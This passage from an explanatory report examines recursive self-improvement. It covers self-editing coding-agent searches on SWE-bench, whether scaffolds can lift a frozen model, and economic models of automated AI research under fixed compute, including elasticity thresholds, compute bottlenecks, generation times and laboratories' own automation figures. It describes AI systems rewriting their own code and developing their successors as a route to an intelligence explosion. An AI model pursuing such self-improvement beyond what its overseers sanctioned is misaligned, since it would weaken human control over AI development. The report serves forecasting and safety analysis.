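However, the edits helped little on average. In the main SWE-bench run, a typical edit fixed about seven tasks and broke about six, and the average change was 1.1 points. He simulated searches in which edits had no average effect but varied as much as the real ones appeared to. The best simulated agent typically scored 51%, and the real search reached 50%. Selection alone could therefore explain the result, though the simulation doesn't prove that it did.

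Better agents also showed no sign of making better edits, which a loop would need in order to accelerate. On SWE-bench, though, 49% of the edits that agents made to themselves produced a working agent, compared with 33% when the original agent edited all its descendants. This gives the search more candidates to choose from, but the benefit is limited because the share can't exceed 100%.

Reports did guide edits in some of He's controlled experiments. Qwen3-4B fixed a question 20 points more often when it saw its own failure on that question than when it saw a similar failure. For Phi-4-mini, the difference was 7 points and could have been chance. In a third case, where an agent wrote Python programs using a small library with planted bugs, seeing a related failure helped as much as seeing the failure itself, because both had the same cause.

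This agent's accuracy on new tasks rose by 4.4 points when it could rewrite the whole library, and by 11.2 points when the researcher pointed it to the faulty part. This fits with the Mendel search's attempt to narrow down the cause before editing, but Liu and colleagues report only the finished agents' scores, not whether the edits fixed the failures that prompted them.

### What a frozen model can still gain

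A scaffold can stop a model from wasting the skills it has, but it can add knowledge or skills only by connecting the model to tools and outside information. In the Darwin search's main SWE-bench run, about 17% of failures involved an empty answer or a full context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once). Better scaffold code could plausibly prevent these. Some of the other failures may have come from the scaffold too, since poor search tools or unclear test output can lead a capable model to a wrong repair.

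Running the same agent code with different models shows that both the code and the model matter. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original Darwin agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the improved one scored 59.5%. The original agent scored 20.0% with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the newer model alone brought no gain, and the simple scaffold must have been limiting it. With o3-mini, the same improved code raised the score only from 23.0% to 33.0%, either because the model was the tighter limit or because the code suited it less well.

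Some scaffold improvements also use more compute on each task. An agent that makes several attempts and picks one can raise its pass@1 toward the model's pass@k, but it can't pick a correct answer that the model never produces. *MetaRSI / RSI2* evaluates improvements under a fixed budget so that an agent doesn't count as better just because it uses more compute.

Scaffolds can still help one of the strongest current models. Iacob and colleagues, whose search also changes its evaluator, tested GPT-6 Astra on held-out DeepSWE tasks at three levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before acting. During both searches, they had tested the agents only at low effort, though the model that edited the agents' code ran at high effort.

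| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Fixed-evaluator search | Changing-evaluator search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 68.8% | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Medium | 76.8% | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| High | 83.0% | 82.1% | 85.7% |

The best scaffold added 13 points at low reasoning effort, about as much as switching to high effort did, but less than 3 points at high effort. The individual figures are uncertain because there were only 28 held-out tasks, but the pattern suggests that scaffolding and extra reasoning partly substitute for each other. Better code can save a lot of compute at a given level of performance while doing much less to raise the model's best performance.

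Theory doesn't determine where that level is. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, proves that a system that only revises its own code can't solve problems beyond what its underlying resources can compute in principle, but this result doesn't give a practical limit. Zhang and colleagues expect the frozen model to limit their search and suggest letting the agent rewrite its own training script as well. They left that for future work, partly because testing each such edit would require training a model.

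## Automated AI research under limited compute

An agent that rewrites its own training script would be part of a much larger loop, in which AI systems help to develop the models that replace them. In each round, a laboratory's researchers and AI agents run experiments on its computers to find better methods, train a new model with those methods and put that model to work on the next one. AI agents can write code and propose experiments much faster than companies can build data centres, so the main dispute is how far the loop could go on a fixed amount of compute.

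### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, explain that even full automation of AI research might not set off the "intelligence explosion" that I. J. Good predicted, because the difficulty of finding improvements may grow faster than better AI can speed up the search. They therefore study self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up while human labour, compute and other outside inputs stay fixed.

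Their basic model tracks algorithmic efficiency, A, which is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. If a better method halves that compute, A doubles. The rate of improvement, Ȧ, depends on A in two ways. Past improvements can make new ones harder or easier to find, and they also make AI systems more capable, which helps with the search. An elasticity measures the size of each effect as the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. The total elasticity is

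E = ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) · ε(C, A),

where C is AI capability and ε(C, A), for example, is the elasticity of capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency.

If E is below 1, the percentage growth rate of A falls toward zero as A rises. If E is exactly 1, A grows exponentially at a steady rate. If E is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising. For example, if A quadruples with E = 0.5, Ȧ only doubles, so the growth rate halves. With E = 1.5, Ȧ rises eightfold and the growth rate doubles.

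In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the first term has been well below 1, so steady progress has required more and more research effort. Self-sustaining acceleration in AI would have to come mainly from the second term, the help that better AI gives to AI research.

### How close AI research is to the threshold

To put numbers into this condition, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They rewrite the condition as a product of three quantities:

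(return to research) × (gain in research effort per index point) × (index points per unit of log efficiency) > 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They estimate that efficiency and effort have each tripled every year, so the return is 1. For the third quantity they use 6.5, because the index has risen by about 6.5 points each time training compute grew by a factor of e (about 2.7), which is equivalent to 4.5 points per doubling. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. The gain in research effort per index point must then be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

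If the return is 1, research effort has to grow as fast as algorithmic efficiency to keep progress from slowing. Gaining another index point takes about 15% more efficiency, so the resulting model has to increase research effort by at least 15%.

The estimated productivity gain is actually 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. More recently, Anthropic engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to 9% per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). Reaching the threshold would have required more than a ninefold gain over the same 16 points.

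Both figures are very uncertain. The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve, and Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of tenfold a year for model development as a whole. If progress were that fast and research effort grew at the rate they assume, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. But research effort may now be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold.

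The 9% is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gain, and faster engineers don't speed up the experiments they have to wait for. One estimate they cite suggests that salaries make up a third of research costs, in which case a 9% gain in labour productivity adds only about 3% to research effort. But the trend may be rising, with the latest of the 16 points worth much more than the first ones. Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

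### Whether research labour can replace compute

The condition treats the elasticities as fixed, but they could fall if AI multiplies research labour while the compute for experiments stays the same. Economists often describe such a shortage with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is the compute for experiments, L is research labour (human or AI), and α is the weight on compute. The parameter ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other, with an elasticity of substitution of σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If ρ is negative, σ is below 1, and each input limits how much progress the other can produce.

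Suppose the two inputs have equal weights (α = 0.5), compute stays at 1, and research labour grows without limit. With a negative ρ, L^ρ shrinks to zero, so output approaches

Y = 0.5^(1/ρ) = 2^(−1/ρ).

The table shows how much faster progress becomes as labour grows. In the last column, ρ is zero, so the formula reduces to the square root of labour.

| Research labour | ρ = −1 | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 |
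|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 4.9 | 10.4 | 31.6 |
| 100,000 times | 2.0 | 5.5 | 19.9 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 5.7 | 32 | no limit |

Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) uses this formula to examine an objection from researchers at Epoch AI. They cited a study of US manufacturing that found an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital, or a ρ of about −0.4. If AI research worked the same way, adding more or smarter AI researchers could never make software progress more than about six times as fast. Even that pace would not last, because improvements become harder to find. The Epoch researchers acknowledged that they knew of no good estimate of this elasticity for AI research.

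### Evidence from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to supply one. They gathered data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year. If firms keep their costs as low as possible, the way they respond to prices reveals how easily one input can replace the other:

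ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant,

where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. A large σ means that firms switch heavily to compute when it gets cheaper relative to staff.

The first version, which uses raw compute, gave σ = 2.58, so compute and labour would be good substitutes. The second version instead counts near-frontier experiments, which are close in size to the largest training runs, and gave σ = −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

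A hypothetical case shows how the same behaviour can support both conclusions. Suppose compute halves in price relative to wages, and a laboratory responds by using six times as much of it per researcher. The laboratory now spends three times as much on compute for every dollar of wages, which gives σ = 2.6 and suggests that compute is replacing labour. But suppose the largest training runs have also become ten times as big. A near-frontier experiment now costs five times as much relative to wages, and the laboratory runs 60% as many of them per researcher. Measured in experiments, σ is only 0.3. The laboratory cut back little for such a large price rise, which suggests that researchers can't do without experiments.

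The data aren't good enough to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute at most firms, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The exact share matters little, but any change in it over time would distort both estimates. The second estimate is especially vulnerable because a fixed share means the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. It also means training compute appears on both sides of the second regression, which may push the estimate of σ towards zero. Many of the wage figures came from job postings and salary websites, and the headcounts didn't separate researchers from other staff.

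In Whitfill and Wu's model, a software-only intelligence explosion is possible if σ, the elasticity of substitution between research compute and cognitive labor, is above 1. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires algorithmic progress to accelerate further progress so strongly that even a constant number of human researchers would produce one. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

### Why compute might not bind soon

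Davidson gives several reasons to doubt that estimates from manufacturing apply to AI research. They typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, but automation could multiply research labour by many thousands. Most also measure effects over a short period. Studies of longer periods find weaker limits, perhaps because firms reorganise production around whichever input is plentiful. Fast AI systems might reorganise research in days or weeks. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, but not of having better ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one.

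Some of these points are only reasons to doubt the manufacturing estimates, which could be wrong in either direction. A stronger argument is that research needs compute only to run experiments, and better software can reduce the compute each experiment needs. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Both inputs in the formula then grow together. Doubling both doubles the output whatever the value of ρ, so the ceiling no longer applies.

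One reply is that research requires near-frontier experiments, and more efficient algorithms don't reduce the compute these take. If a laboratory uses such algorithms to train a better model on the same compute, an experiment close to the size of that training run takes as much compute as before. Davidson answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past decade. This made near-frontier experiments scarcer, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. That is good evidence against a strict limit but weaker evidence against a partial one, because laboratories have also been doubling or tripling their staff each year, which may have made up for some of the missing experiments.

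Research on the scale of experiments gives the sceptics some support. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, which estimated that algorithms for pre-training improved by 2.5 times a year at the largest scales but only 1.5 times at small scales. Small experiments may therefore miss some of the most valuable improvements. In an extreme version of this pattern, capability is

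C = min(A, T) · T,

where T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until compute catches up. But laboratories may have found methods that suit large scales because they were planning to use ever more compute. If compute stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs.

Davidson also doubts the implied speed limits, because he considers a ceiling below ten times today's pace implausible. He thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, a range based on his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers about what unlimited labour could achieve, rather than on an independent measurement. He expects compute to make little difference within this range until research labour has grown by several orders of magnitude. In the table, however, a thousandfold increase in labour already makes progress three times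 as fast with ρ = 0 as with ρ = −0.2.

Overall, he gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, ask how much progress would follow if AI fully automated AI research. They imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. With compute fixed, they estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would.

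Their median estimate is that software progress would at first be eight times as fast. With 900 times the labour, the formula above gives 4.8 times at ρ = −0.4 and 10.2 times at ρ = −0.2, so their starting point is compatible with a compute limit. Later progress depends more on their assumption that σ equals 1. If σ were lower, additional AI labour would bring progress closer to a ceiling. However, they also assume fixed compute, whereas laboratories would probably keep adding hardware, which would speed up progress.

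### How long each round takes

Even a loop with plenty of compute needs time to train and test each new model. Toby Ord analysed the consequences in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published in August 2026. He calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time. Many earlier models treat improvement as continuous, so their equations can send capability to infinity within a finite time. In a loop with separate rounds, this requires

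T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … to have a finite sum,

where Tₙ is the length of round n, and the gains from all the rounds must also add up to infinity. Rounds therefore have to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite time. If there is any minimum length, capability can't become infinite by a fixed date, however much each round adds.

Ord illustrates this with a 1985 model by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI systems take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and after four years there have been infinitely many doublings. If no doubling can take less than a month, the first five still take just under four years in total, but each later one takes a month. Speed then grows exponentially by about 4,000-fold a year, which is still extremely fast, but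 it never becomes infinite.

The minimum time for a round differs greatly between parts of the process. Ord's examples range from seconds for a new scaffold to months for better pre-training and decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology. Very short loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes. He thinks progress could plausibly speed up as automation shortens the rounds, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off.

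Ord's analysis also implies that an elasticity above Cunningham and colleagues' threshold of 1 today is only some evidence of a coming explosion. The outcome depends on how the elasticity and the generation time change later, which can't be measured now. Ord suggests requiring laboratories to report their generation times.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar conclusion with a number borrowed from the study of epidemics. His reproduction number is

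R = χa/σ,

where a is how strongly better AI raises later research productivity, χ is the share of that gain that survives testing and deployment, and σ here is the rate at which research gets harder. If R is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles. But those gains can grow by at most a factor of R per cycle, however fast the research itself goes. With R = 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the limit is 2.25-fold a year.

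Burtsev finds that a laboratory can gain a lot without reaching R = 1. In one illustrative scenario, R stays below 1 throughout, but AI assistance still cuts the time to reach a chosen high level of capability from 96 years to 74. Laboratories can also cross the threshold together when none does alone. Suppose an improvement at either of two laboratories produces 0.7 units of further improvement there and 0.4 units at the other. Each laboratory's own R is only 0.7, but the pair's is 1.1. Burtsev's parameter values are assumptions, so these scenarios show what could happen but not how likely it is.

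### Narrow gains and temporary spurts

A loop can accelerate without making AI better at everything. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research. AI might therefore improve rapidly at tasks that are easy to check, such as making code run faster, and slowly at tasks with no clear score. Rapid progress on narrow tasks might eventually lead to methods, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples, that also help with broad ones.

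AI may also speed up some parts of model development much more than others. Suppose training has two stages, each taking 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only the second. Repeatedly halving that stage's compute reduces the total from 100 units to 75, 62.5 and 56.25. The total can't fall below 50, so overall efficiency can at most double. An observer who measured only the first few improvements might mistake this spurt for self-sustaining acceleration. A spurt can also end because a component approaches its own limit. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

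METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, found signs of such a limit in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. AI agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. METR estimated that each 1% increase in speed from human contributors cost about $2,500, and their returns fell much more slowly than the agents'. The agents' results come from a single run on one small task, so they are only weak evidence about research at a large laboratory, but they suggest that running more copies of the same agent helps much less than using a better agent.

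In Burtsev's model, acceleration is temporary for the more general reason that progress gets harder as researchers use up the opportunities within one approach, and R falls back below 1. A new architecture or training method could then start another period of acceleration.

### What the laboratories report

Cunningham and colleagues collected several measurements that AI laboratories have published of their own automation. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers, and found that Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown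 100-fold in six months.

All of these figures are self-reported, and none measures how much faster research is going. More lines of code may not mean more useful results. Even if eight times as much code meant eight times the productivity, the gain over the same 16 index points would be about 14% per point, just under the 15% threshold. METR's survey of technical workers found much smaller self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or 2–4% per point. Both calculations are approximate because the surveys and the index cover different people and periods.

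OpenAI's figure shows how quickly the company is giving more of its compute to AI agents, but without the starting share it's hard to interpret. A 100-fold rise could take the share from 0.1% to 10%, or from 0.5% to 50%. The difference matters because Cunningham and colleagues offer a second way to estimate the gain per index point:

gain per point = γ · S,

where S is the share of all research spending that goes on running AI researchers, and γ measures how much one index point is worth compared with running more copies. They estimate γ at 0.15 to 0.3. At the upper end, a gain of 15% per point would require AI researchers to account for about half of all research spending. At the lower end, even 100% would barely be enough.

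The same formula implies that a 9% gain requires a share of at least 30%, but Cunningham and colleagues think the true share is probably still low. Either the 9% is too high, or the estimate of γ, which relies on work from 2023, is out of date. Laboratories could help settle this by publishing how much they spend on running AI researchers, or by randomly assigning staff to use older or newer models and comparing their progress.

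### Paying for more compute

A laboratory doesn't have to work with fixed compute for long if better models bring in more revenue. That revenue pays for more chips, which help train better models. It can also pay for new data, which becomes more valuable as the stock of unused human text shrinks. Cunningham and colleagues show that this financing loop adds to the research loop, so the two together could cross the threshold when neither would alone.

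On their assumptions, and leaving out data and the extra compute for experiments, the research and budget gains from each index point must together exceed about 15%. If the research gain is 9%, a budget gain of 6–7% would be enough. Nobody has reliably measured the budget gain. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but much of that growth could come from customers adopting existing models. The calculation also ignores the time needed to turn revenue into working computers. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* notes that delays are shortest in the software loop and longest in chip production, because it requires new factories.

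Laboratories may run out of capital before they reach other limits. They fund most of their spending with outside investment, so their budgets depend on investors' expectations as well as revenue. If each further gain in capability requires several times as much training compute, spending eventually has to grow faster than the economy that supports it. Investors could withdraw sooner if revenue falls behind spending.

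Chips are another possible limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, while the training compute of notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If both trends continued, the share of the world's capacity that a leading training run uses would rise by 20–50% every year. That share can't rise indefinitely, and its growth would leave less compute for experiments and customers.

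Data centres also need power, cooling and local consent. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and the projects cancelled over the previous three years were worth $85 billion.

Burtsev uses an example to show how much the speed of construction matters. In it, a human-level AI system needs half the compute available when researchers work out how to build it, and a far more capable system needs 100 times as much as the first. Capacity therefore has to grow 50-fold before the second system can run. At the rate he assumes, about 28% a year, this would take nearly 16 years, even if the software were ready sooner. At the recent rate of 3.3-fold a year, it would take a little over three years.
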